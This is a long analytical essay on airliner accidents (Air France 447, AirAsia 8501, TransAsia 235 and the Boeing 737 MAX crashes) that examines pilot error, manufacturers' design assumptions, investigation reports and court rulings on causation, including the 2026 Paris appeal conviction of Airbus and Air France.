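Other details in BEA's report suggest why the co-pilot might have raised the nose, although none proves what he was thinking. The blockage also disturbs the altitude calculation, and the main instruments would have shown a false loss of 300 to 350 feet, which a pilot might reasonably want to climb back. BEA also notes that pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger, partly because of how their theory courses present it, although modern airliners are much less exposed to the old hazards of high speed. A pilot who cannot trust the speed display and fears flying too fast may prefer to have the nose up.

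### What the earlier incidents show about the pilots

Pitot icing was a known problem before this flight. BEA studied other losses of airspeed in cruise on A330s and the related A340, and Air France crews had encountered the same icing repeatedly in 2008 and 2009. Those crews landed and filed safety reports.

Earlier crews survived the fault, which counts to some extent against the pilots of Air France 447 because it shows that crews could get through it. But those earlier crews may not have understood it. A crew that was slow to identify the fault could have survived without applying the right procedure, by leaving the nose and the thrust roughly where they were. One crash after several safe landings also does not mean that this crew was unusually bad. If one competent crew in thirty would mishandle the fault, an airline that encounters it thirty times should expect about one accident, and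 the pilots on that flight may be no worse than their colleagues.

The training records also contain evidence for both sides. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the previous season, the captain less than six weeks before the accident and the flying co-pilot four months before, so the problem was not new to them. But the flying co-pilot had less recent practice with the stall that followed. His listed stall exercises dated from his training on the smaller A320 in 2004, and they concentrated on recognising an approaching stall rather than recovering from a full one. His later courses for the A330 and A340 covered only what was different about those aircraft.

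### BEA's account

BEA summarised the accident as a succession of six events. First, the measured airspeeds disagreed, which disconnected the autopilot and changed the control law. The other five events concern the crew. They made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and corrected the climb too late and too little. They also did not recognise the approaching stall and never diagnosed the stall itself.

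BEA works under Annex 13's rule against apportioning blame, and its list describes what happened in order without ranking the causes. Read alone, the list still seems to blame the pilots, and CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* summarises the 2012 finding as a crew that pushed its aircraft into a stall after mishandling a sensor problem. BEA addressed its 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, which could change pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, the handling of incident reports and the supervision of airlines for every crew.

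### An acquittal and a conviction

The prosecution of the two companies nearly ended several times. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019. A chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal in 2021 and sent the case to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

That court did find negligence. Judge Sylvie Daunis listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Firstpost's *France* counts two by Air France, both concerning how it circulated a note on the faulty pitot tubes to its pilots. Airbus's failings included withholding information from airlines and not replacing models of the tube that seemed to freeze more often. But the judges held that "no certain causal link" between the errors and the accident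 could be proven, according to DW's *France* (2023). Despite the acquittal, they accepted that the companies were liable to the families in civil law, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026).

Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial, but then appealed against the verdict. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. The court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France.

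| Company | Fault | What the court thought better conduct would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No message on the cockpit's failure display to explain the cause in the first seconds | The crew could have reacted as they needed to |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure introduced before the accident | The crew could have recovered, since experts thought this still possible at 35,000 feet |
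| Airbus | Rating the failure "major" when it belonged in the more serious "dangerous" category | The European regulator could have ordered corrective action, and the aircraft could have been grounded |
| Airbus | Silence and delay in informing airlines | Airlines could have decided sooner on better training |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew could have dealt with the situation |
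| Air France | Too little attention to its crews' incident reports of 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The Standard reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible for the crash". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, criticised the trial court for overlooking the causal chain in which the pilots had acted.

### Where the two courts parted

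Both courts found the companies negligent and looked for a causal link that was certain, but they seem to have differed over what had to be certain.

The trial court's doubts are understandable. If Air France had trained its pilots better for icing at high altitude, this co-pilot would have been more likely to keep the nose down in the dark with alarms sounding, but nobody can be sure he would have. The same is true of a clearer message on the display, or a better procedure that he might not have remembered. Whenever a remedy works only through a person's reaction, the counterfactual test depends on a guess about how that person would have reacted.

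The appeal judges avoided much of this problem by considering an earlier step in the causal chain. They found that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. Under this test, the court must be certain that the companies' negligence helped to put an unprepared crew in front of a failure it could not understand. The crew's mistakes then count as part of the harm that the negligence made possible, so they do not break the causal link between the negligence and the deaths.

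The judges also treated the faults as an accumulation over several years. This matters because the usual test can clear everybody when several safeguards are missing at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correcting any one of the six faults would have given the flight a 30 per cent chance of survival, independently of the others. Correcting only one would probably not have saved it, but correcting all six would have raised the chance to about 88 per cent. A court that examines the faults one at a time could acquit on each and miss their combined effect.

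But by the same arithmetic, correcting only Airbus's four faults would give 76 per cent, and correcting only Air France's two would give 51, so part of the case against each company would rest on the other's negligence. The real faults were also not independent, because most of the remedies would have had to work through the same two or three pilots. Even 88 per cent is not certainty. Adding up the faults makes the conviction more persuasive, but the conviction also depends on the court's decision to ask about the situation the crew were in rather than the crash itself. A court taking that approach could probably connect almost any gap in training to almost any accident, unless it also required proof that the company knew of the danger.

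The companies argued that the pilots' faults alone had caused the accident and so broke the chain of causation, which is close to the doctrine of intervening cause. The court rejected this argument outright. That doctrine depends on foreseeability, and by 2009 the companies knew of a series of incidents. They could foresee that crews would struggle when all the airspeed readings failed at high altitude, without predicting this co-pilot's exact actions.

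Airbus's rating of the failure is the strongest item on the list because one of its consequences does not depend on the pilots. If a more serious rating had led the regulator to ground aircraft with those tubes, this crew would not have encountered the fault. However, the court found only that a higher rating would have allowed a grounding, not that the regulator would have ordered one.

### The pilot-error defence

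The evidence for pilot error is substantial. One speed display recovered within half a minute, and the crew had recently practised the failure. A colleague was telling the co-pilot at the controls to descend, but he kept pulling the nose up through most of a 54-second stall warning. At the trial, Airbus pointed to erratic actions and bad choices by the crew, and BEA's sequence of events supports much of that. Airbus added in *AF447 Flight* (2026), its statement after the verdict, that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal.

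The appeal court did not deny that the pilots may have made errors. It held that they were not equipped for an "extremely complex" failure, and Madec said that nothing could be held against them. These positions are consistent, because an error need not be culpable. But the conviction required only that the companies' negligence contributed to the deaths, not that the pilots were blameless. Calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible" is hard to square with the evidence if the phrase describes causes as well as guilt, since a badly prepared crew can still fly worse than its preparation would lead one to expect.

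The 2026 judgment, which came nearly seventeen years after the crash, places legal responsibility on the companies, the reverse of the moral crumple zone that Elish saw in this accident. The pilots' union SNPL had joined the case to argue that the accident could not be attributed to the pilots alone, and in TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447 : Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel* it welcomes the ruling as an essential step.

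The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum for the offence, and ordered them to pay the full costs of the proceedings. CNA puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France, quoted in Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, pointed out that its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice". The appeals will address questions of law rather than what happened in the cockpit, so the court's view of causation may matter more there than the pilots' flying. They were apparently still pending in early October 2026.

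### The Swiftair conviction

On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court reasoned in much the same way about the Spanish airline Swiftair, whose MD-83 had crashed in Mali in July 2014 on a flight for Air Algérie, killing 116 people. According to Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger*, the anti-icing system was off, ice formed in pressure sensors, the engines slowed automatically, and the crew did not react properly before the aircraft stalled. As in the Air France judgment, the crew's failure did not excuse the company that had trained them. The court found that negligence in training the crew had "contributed with certainty" to the accident and imposed the same maximum fine of 225,000 euros. But it was more selective about the training. It rejected some of the prosecution's arguments, as HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* reports, and relied on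 two lapses, an inadequate check of the captain's skills and too few refresher flights after a period of inactivity. The manufacturer was not convicted alongside the airline, and press accounts contain nothing like Madec's statement that the pilots were beyond reproach. The evidence about the crew was also more limited, because investigators could not use the aircraft's black box, and Swiftair's lawyers argued that nobody would ever know what the pilots had said. A Spanish court had dismissed the case in 2016. Swiftair had ten days to appeal and did not immediately say whether it would.

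## AirAsia 8501 and TransAsia 235: crews who switched off working equipment

On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected by itself. Two other airliners crashed within six weeks of each other, in December 2014 and February 2015, after their crews disabled working equipment they needed. On AirAsia 8501 somebody in the cockpit apparently cut the power to two working computers. On TransAsia 235 the captain shut down the only engine still producing thrust.

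### Four warnings in fifteen minutes

AirAsia 8501, an Airbus A320 with 162 people on board, left Surabaya in Indonesia for Singapore early on 28 December 2014. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. The trouble began in the *rudder travel limiter*, which restricts how far the rudder can swing at high speed because a large movement could overload the structure. Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter and steady the aircraft from side to side. If both stop working, the autopilot disconnects.

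KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), the official Indonesian account, traces the fault to cracked solder on both of the limiter's circuit boards. The unit sits in the tail, and an investigator quoted by The Jakarta Post (2015) thought repeated swings between heat on the ground and about −50 °C in flight had probably caused the cracks. Whenever the limiter failed, a chime sounded and a cockpit screen displayed instructions to switch the two computers off and on again, one at a time, with their push buttons.

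The flight recorders give this sequence, counted from the first of the four warnings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | First warning. The crew follow the displayed procedure and the limiter recovers |
| 8 min 22 s | Second warning, same response |
| 12 min 31 s | Third warning, same response |
| 14 min 26 s | Fourth warning |
| 15 min 18 s | The first computer loses power |
| 15 min 34 s | The second computer loses power. The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls left |
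| About 15 min 43 s | The co-pilot moves his side-stick, with the aircraft banked at 54 degrees |
| 16 min 13 s | The stall warning becomes continuous |
| 16 min 31 s | The aircraft peaks at 38,500 feet, banked at 104 degrees |
| 19 min 25 s | The recording ends just above the sea |

The recorders do not show who cut the power or how. Power returned to each computer after roughly ten seconds, and although a circuit breaker can trip by itself, somebody has to push it back in. The traces also matched a recording from three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the same breakers on the ground. KNKT therefore thought a breaker reset was likely, but officials cautioned that they had no proof, according to Airwise's *Faulty Component, Crew Response Factors In AirAsia Crash*.

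Restoring power did not restart the computers' functions. A pilot also had to press each computer's button off and on, and nobody did. The first computer regained power before the second lost it, so the crew may have believed that one of them was always working, but neither was working after the second lost power.

The power cut also moved the rudder 2 degrees to the left. Each computer has two breakers, and the rudder moves like this only if somebody pulls the alternating-current breaker before the direct-current one. The aircraft rolled at 6 degrees a second, and neither pilot touched a stick for nine seconds. The breakers for the second computer are behind the co-pilot's seat, and a pilot has to get up to reach them. If the captain left his seat to pull them, that might help explain why his stick did not move for the first 19 seconds.

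The co-pilot nearly levelled the wings within two seconds of taking the stick, so the aircraft was still controllable. But he also pulled the nose up and kept pulling. The captain repeatedly called out "pull down", a contradictory instruction, and the co-pilot pulled harder. An A320 adds the two signals together when both pilots move their sticks, so the captain's slight push forward could not cancel the co-pilot's almost full pull back. The captain never announced that he was taking control. He held down the button that disables the other stick twice, for only two seconds and later for five. The stall warning drowned out the spoken alert that both sticks were in use.

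The aircraft then fell at about 12,000 feet a minute with its wings and nose roughly level, and all 162 people on board died. The pilots had practised recovering from an approaching stall, always with the nose high, and KNKT thought they might not have recognised a stall with the nose level.

### A fault that passed every test

The airline's maintenance records for 2014 list 23 problems with the limiter, which became more frequent towards the end of the year. Engineers usually reset the computers, ran a self-test and closed the case if it passed, as it usually did. The troubleshooting manual called for replacing an electronic module in the limiter if the problem persisted, but a passed test ended the procedure before that step. The airline defined a defect as repetitive only after three failed repair attempts within three days. Staff counted each passed test as a successful repair, so no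 fault met the definition. The monthly reliability report for November noted four pilot reports of the problem and concluded "No further action required".

Many faults never reached the maintenance log. Between 21 and 27 December, pilots reported two faults, but the flight recorder registered at least nine. On 19 December, the limiter failed 22 times in two flights, which the airline logged as a single event.

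On 25 December engineers finally replaced a part, one of the computers, but the workshop that examined it found no fault. Two days later the warning returned. Resetting a computer cleared the warning for a while, which made the computer look like the source of the trouble to both engineers and pilots, although the broken part was in the tail.

The captain of Flight 8501 had been in command of the aircraft on 25 December. He watched an engineer reset the breakers and asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back. The engineer answered that he could, whenever the cockpit display showed an instruction to reset. When the fault reappeared before take-off, the captain asked about pulling the breaker, and the engineer then saw that day's co-pilot leave his seat. KNKT suggests that this experience may have given the captain the idea of resetting the breakers in flight. However, only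 the first reset had cleared the fault, and both were done on the ground.

### If the crew had tolerated the warning

If the crew had left the computers on, the flight would probably have been safe. KNKT states that the limiter's failure did not threaten the flight, because the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the computers' other functions would have kept working. The rudder limit would have stayed at its last setting, and the pilots would have heard a chime every few minutes on the way to Singapore.

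On 19 December, the limiter failed nine times on one flight and thirteen on the next, including twice during the landing approach. The crews used the displayed reset each time and landed safely. The cracked solder was therefore a minor fault in the sense used here, and almost all the harm came from escalation. This happened in two steps. The crew of Flight 8501 cut the power, which left the aircraft flyable, and then stalled it.

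### TransAsia 235: the wrong engine

TransAsia 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, took off from Taipei's Songshan airport on 4 February 2015 with 58 people on board. When an engine fails, an automatic system *feathers* its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. An intermittent signal in the system's right-engine unit probably triggered it when it should not have. The right propeller stopped producing thrust, but the plane climbed on its left engine, as a twin-engine airliner can.

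The captain disconnected the autopilot and began to reduce power on the working left engine. Taiwan Today gives the investigators' account of what followed. He moved the lever from 75 to 49 degrees, and a stall warning sounded seven seconds later. The crew shut down the left engine 46 seconds after the right propeller had feathered, according to preliminary data reported by Insurance Journal (2015). The pilots twice tried to re-engage the autopilot. They then discovered that neither engine had power and tried to restart one. The captain realised only eight seconds before the crash that he had throttled back the wrong engine. The aircraft struck a taxi on a bridge and fell into the Keelung River about three minutes after take-off. Forty-three people died and 15 survived.

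Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found in its *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016) that the fault appeared before the aircraft left the ground and should have led the crew to abandon the take-off at low speed, leaving them safely on the runway. According to PropertyCasualty360's (2016) summary of the findings, the crew could still have prevented the accident once airborne by steadying the aircraft first and then working out which engine had the problem.

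TransAsia had reasons to expect trouble with both the feathering system and the captain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system had failed in this way twice before without an accident, and the engine's manufacturer had issued service instructions about it. TransAsia had not properly informed its crews or given them clear instructions for a fault during take-off. The council's managing director told the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS that the captain's training records showed repeated difficulty with abnormal procedures and engine trouble. He had needed retraining and re-examination to pass, and TransAsia had not dealt with the risk.

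### The two reports compared

Both investigators work under Annex 13, but they organised their findings differently.

| | KNKT on AirAsia 8501 | Aviation Safety Council on TransAsia 235 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Cracked solder, a contributing factor | Intermittent feathering signal, the probable trigger |
| Maintenance | Unresolved repeated fault, a contributing factor | Known failures and the manufacturer's service instructions |
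| Procedure | Ambiguous rule on resets and no approved way to handle repeated warnings, both listed only as findings | Crew did not follow procedures; airline's take-off instructions were unclear |
| Training | No A320 training in recovering from extreme attitudes, listed only as a finding | Captain's poor record, which the airline did not act on |
| Crew | Response to the fourth warning and later handling, both contributing factors | Failure to identify the fault and respond properly, the main cause |
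| Regulator | Audits missed the gaps in training and maintenance, listed only as a finding | Insufficient oversight of the airline, a contributory factor |
| Ranked? | No | Yes, with the crew first |

Press accounts of the Taiwanese report make clear that it ranked the crew's actions first among the causes. AINonline's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) puts the crew's failure first, then lists the airline's management and the regulator's oversight as contributory. FlightGlobal also mentions many factors but writes that the council ultimately attributed the disaster to the crew's actions. The Taipei Times (2016) opens its article by saying that pilot error was to blame.

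KNKT did not rank its contributing factors, which left journalists freer to choose which cause to emphasize. The South China Morning Post blamed the malfunctioning rudder system, while Aviation Today (2015) put pilot error first. KNKT's list still implies a ranking, because it leaves some causes out. Its five factors cover the solder, the maintenance analysis and the crew's actions, while the reset rule, the missing training and the regulator appear only among 55 numbered findings. Yet KNKT defines a contributing factor as anything whose removal would have prevented the accident or reduced the harm, and a flat ban on pulling those breakers in flight might well have done that.

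The evidence against the TransAsia crew is stronger. They faced one fault, had a standard procedure for it and shut down the wrong engine. But blaming the crew first makes it easy to miss that the airline had let the captain keep flying despite his known difficulties in handling engine trouble. The regulator also knew the airline had problems. Another TransAsia ATR 72 had crashed in July 2014, killing 48 people. Insurance Journal reports that the airline won a delay to a safety rule introduced specifically for it after that crash.

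### Whether the alarm invited the reset

The timing of the repeated alarm on AirAsia 8501 is one reason to blame it for what the crew did. The gaps between the four warnings were about eight, four and two minutes, so the prescribed procedure seemed to work for less time after each use. The crew were also steering around storms and had asked to climb. KNKT thought the procedure's repeated failure might have led them to consider something else.

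The crew had few approved alternatives. The Emergency Cancel button would have silenced the warning for the rest of the flight, and it worked well in the investigators' simulator. But Airbus's manual reserved it for false warnings, and this one was real. The prescribed reset procedure also set no limit on repeated resets. An instruction to leave the limiter off after the second or third failure would have given the crew an approved way to stop. KNKT recommended that Airbus consider a better way to manage repeated warnings.

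The crew of Flight 8501 had a prescribed procedure that had worked three times, and the crews of 19 December kept using it through far more warnings. A nuisance alarm therefore cannot fully explain the improvised reset. The captain had recently seen an engineer use what looked like a stronger remedy, which probably mattered more than the number of warnings.

It is less clear whether he broke a rule. Airbus's handbook told crews, as a general rule, to reset in flight only the computers on a list, and these breakers were not on it. But it also said that crews must "fully understand the consequences" before acting on other computers, which implies that they could sometimes do so. No Airbus document described the consequences of pulling these breakers in flight. Even if the handbook allowed the reset, the crew probably did not meet its condition. They had less than a minute to discuss it, and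 the co-pilot's slow reaction suggests that he did not expect to lose the autopilot. The handbook deserves criticism for this ambiguity, but the ambiguity only partly excuses the reset.

TransAsia 235 shows that a crew can disable the wrong equipment without first getting a series of nuisance warnings. Code7700, a website on flying technique, concludes from the accident that pilots who do not fall back on standard procedures under stress may improvise something fatal. That is good advice for pilots, but this captain's records had already shown that he struggled with those procedures, so the airline needed to do more than have the right procedure in its manual.

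## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: what designers assumed pilots would do

Two crews flying the Boeing 737 MAX had to stop software from pushing the nose down, whereas the crews of AirAsia 8501 and TransAsia 235 had switched off equipment they needed. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

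On each flight, the trouble started with one faulty sensor. The fault would have destroyed the aircraft if the pilots had done nothing. It counts as minor only because a prescribed remedy existed, and Boeing's design relied on the pilots to apply it.

### MCAS and the cut-out switches

A pilot raises or lowers a 737's nose by moving the control column, which moves a hinged panel on the tail called the elevator. An electric motor can also tilt the whole horizontal tail surface, called the stabilizer, so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. Adjusting the stabilizer this way is called trimming. Boeing measures the stabilizer's position in units, where 4 is neutral and positions below 4 push the nose down.

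The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. If a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse it with thumb switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, so a sensor stuck on a high reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

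Two cut-out switches between the pilots disconnect the trim motor. They stop MCAS but also disable the thumb switches, so pilots must then trim by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing's procedure for a "runaway stabilizer" used these switches. Pilots were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic thrust, cut out the motor and trim by hand.

### The flight that landed

On the evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just fitted a replacement sensor on the left side, and it read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and the shaking continued for the whole flight. The left-hand speed and altitude displays also disagreed with those on the right.

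After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew trimmed it back up each time and then noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system, but the maintenance log contained no record of the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer procedure. The aircraft took off the next morning with the same sensor, and the new crew did not know which remedy had worked.

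### Lion Air 610

MCAS first activated after the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. KNKT's timeline then lists 21 activations in a little over five minutes. The captain trimmed against each one, keeping the aircraft near 5,000 feet and the stabilizer mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units, but he never used the cut-out switches.

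The first officer was busy with a different procedure, the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the captain had asked for. He took 72 seconds to find it and at one point reported that there was none. He was still reading it more than two and a half minutes later, between calls from a controller who kept giving new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control, and the timeline records no warning about the captain's trimming. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force when the aircraft began falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended eight seconds later.

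The captain had contained the fault for over five minutes by trimming, apparently without diagnosing it, but this protected the aircraft only while he did the trimming himself.

### Ethiopian 302

By the time of the second crash, pilots had been told about MCAS. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the switches.

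The times below come from *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). They are measured from the failure of the left angle-of-attack sensor, just after take-off.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The left sensor's reading diverges and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, against about 15 on the right. The captain's stick shaker starts |
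| 12 s | The captain makes the first of three attempts to engage the autopilot |
| 39 s | The autopilot engages, then disconnects 33 seconds later |
| 1 min 16 s | The flaps are up. MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds, from 4.6 units to 2.1 |
| 1 min 30 s | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 1 min 38 s | MCAS activates again. The captain reverses it with 9 seconds of trim |
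| 1 min 54 s | The crew use the cut-out switches, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units |
| 2 min 37 s | The overspeed warning starts and continues to the end |
| 3 min 12 s | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
| 4 min 27 s | Two short electric trim inputs show that the crew have turned the motor back on |
| 4 min 37 s | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds, to 1 unit |
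| 5 min | The recordings end |

The crew found the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. But they cut out the motor while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were also still near take-off thrust, and the faster the aircraft flew, the harder it was to pull the column or turn the trim wheel.

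Turning the motor back on broke the FAA's instruction, but it was the quickest way to relieve the force on the column. The Lion Air captain had done the same the evening before the first crash, but he cut the motor out again as soon as the trouble returned. The Ethiopian crew needed to hold the trim switch until the column was easy to move and then cut out the motor. They would have had to hold it for roughly twelve seconds, judging by how far their earlier nine-second input had moved the stabilizer. Instead, they made two short inputs, and MCAS activated five seconds later. The recorders do not show why they stopped.

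### What Boeing assumed

The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. In September 2019 it published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which examined how Boeing had judged the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately use the trim to relieve any heavy force on the column. If the push continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure from memory. The assumed reaction time was three seconds (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column when MCAS started, but he did not use the trim for another 14 seconds, and then only briefly.

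Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause this, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. Boeing's safety assessment of the trim system did not consider how those alarms would affect pilots' responses. A pilot who knows the trim is faulty can find the right checklist much more easily than one who feels the column getting heavy while also facing a possible stall and two different airspeeds.

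Based on its assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The Paris appeal court later criticised Airbus for giving the Air France 447 failure the same rating. Both ratings depended on what the manufacturer expected pilots to do.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The NTSB therefore addressed its seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alarm that could accompany a failure, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and write those tests into its rules. The last two recommendations called for standards, and then a requirement, for cockpit systems that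 show a crew which action matters most.

According to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board*, Boeing held that the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed a longstanding procedure. The crew that landed in Jakarta shows that this was possible, but they used the switches only after several activations, and the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. Three crews are a small sample, but the design depended on them, and two of the three flights crashed.

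The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, cautioned that the agency had not analysed the pilots' actions in its recommendations. The recommendations are strong evidence that Boeing tested the wrong situation, but they do not show how well either crew flew.

### Nine factors in Indonesia

KNKT published its final report on Lion Air 610 in October 2019. As with AirAsia 8501, it listed contributing factors without ranking them. Five of the nine concern the design and certification of the aircraft:

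- incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond
- acceptance of a single sensor on the strength of those assumptions
- MCAS's reliance on that sensor
- the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training
- an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors that Boeing had not correctly enabled

Two factors concern the replacement sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the installation test did not detect the error. Another factor is the incomplete log entry after the previous flight. The ninth is the crew's failure to manage the alarms, the repeated activations and the radio calls. KNKT attributed this failure both to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses already noted during training. The first officer's records, for example, mention difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight.

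This list includes failings by each party, although readers could still disagree about which mattered most. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst, while DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions poorly trained pilots alongside the malfunctioning sensor in its opening lines. Boeing (2019) commended the investigators.

### The dispute over Ethiopia's report

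EAIB named only MCAS in its probable cause, which is reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. EAIB described repeated nose-down inputs caused by a false sensor reading and called the activation "unrecoverable". All the contributing factors in its report also concern MCAS.

The NTSB and France's BEA, which had helped read the flight recorders, agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash but objected that the report said too little about the crew. Annex 13 allows countries taking part in an investigation to have their comments appended to the final report. EAIB left out the NTSB's comments and linked to a BEA document that was not the version BEA had asked it to append. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself (NTSB, 2022), and BEA did the same a week later.

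BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* focuses on the period before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker went off, the crew were supposed to follow a stall procedure that begins with disengaging the autopilot and automatic thrust. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the automatic thrust stayed on. The pilots hardly discussed what was happening. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flight time, seemed overwhelmed, and BEA complained that EAIB had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that showed this. BEA also criticised the crew for trimming too little and not reducing thrust.

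BEA also criticized Ethiopian Airlines for sending pilots the new information about MCAS only through Logipad, a document system that did not show whether they had read or understood it. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had required airlines to distribute Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training.

EAIB's word "unrecoverable" is hard to defend for the whole of Ethiopian 302's flight. The earlier Lion Air crew recovered from repeated MCAS activations, and the captain of Lion Air 610 countered more than twenty. The word fits Ethiopian 302's last seconds much better, because the aircraft was then diving faster than its crew could correct. EAIB's list of contributing factors is also incomplete by KNKT's standard, which includes anything that made the accident more likely or worse. The crew's failure to reduce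 thrust meets that standard, because reducing it would have given them a much better chance of moving the trim wheel.

The NTSB argued that proper crew management "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". That is probably true, but it resembles the assumption the NTSB had criticised in 2019. A crew facing several alarms at once might fail to choose the right procedure, and this crew had three to choose from within about a minute. BEA criticised the crew's actions in the first phase, but without MCAS those early mistakes would probably have led only to an untidy return to the airport, since the aircraft was still flying and its right-hand instruments were working.

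The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. EAIB blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB and BEA concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. BEA cited wind-tunnel tests and analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, and said the results had been sent to EAIB in 2019. The NTSB also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines the information four months before the crash. But sending the information did not by itself prepare pilots to use it under stress.

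Each side had a reason to prefer its own account, since EAIB answers to a government that owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. The evidence supports adding the crew and the airline to EAIB's list while still assigning most of the responsibility to the design. A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and pilots could not use the cut-out switches to stop it without also losing electric trim.

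### The criminal cases

The American prosecutions concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but suspended the case under an agreement worth more than $2.5 billion. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots would need.

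Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government had made him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. The acquittal does not establish that he was a scapegoat.

That October the judge in both cases, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the passengers counted as victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that an honest account of MCAS would have led to better training, and that better-trained pilots would have saved the aircraft. Six months later, the French trial court in the Air France case rejected this kind of reasoning.

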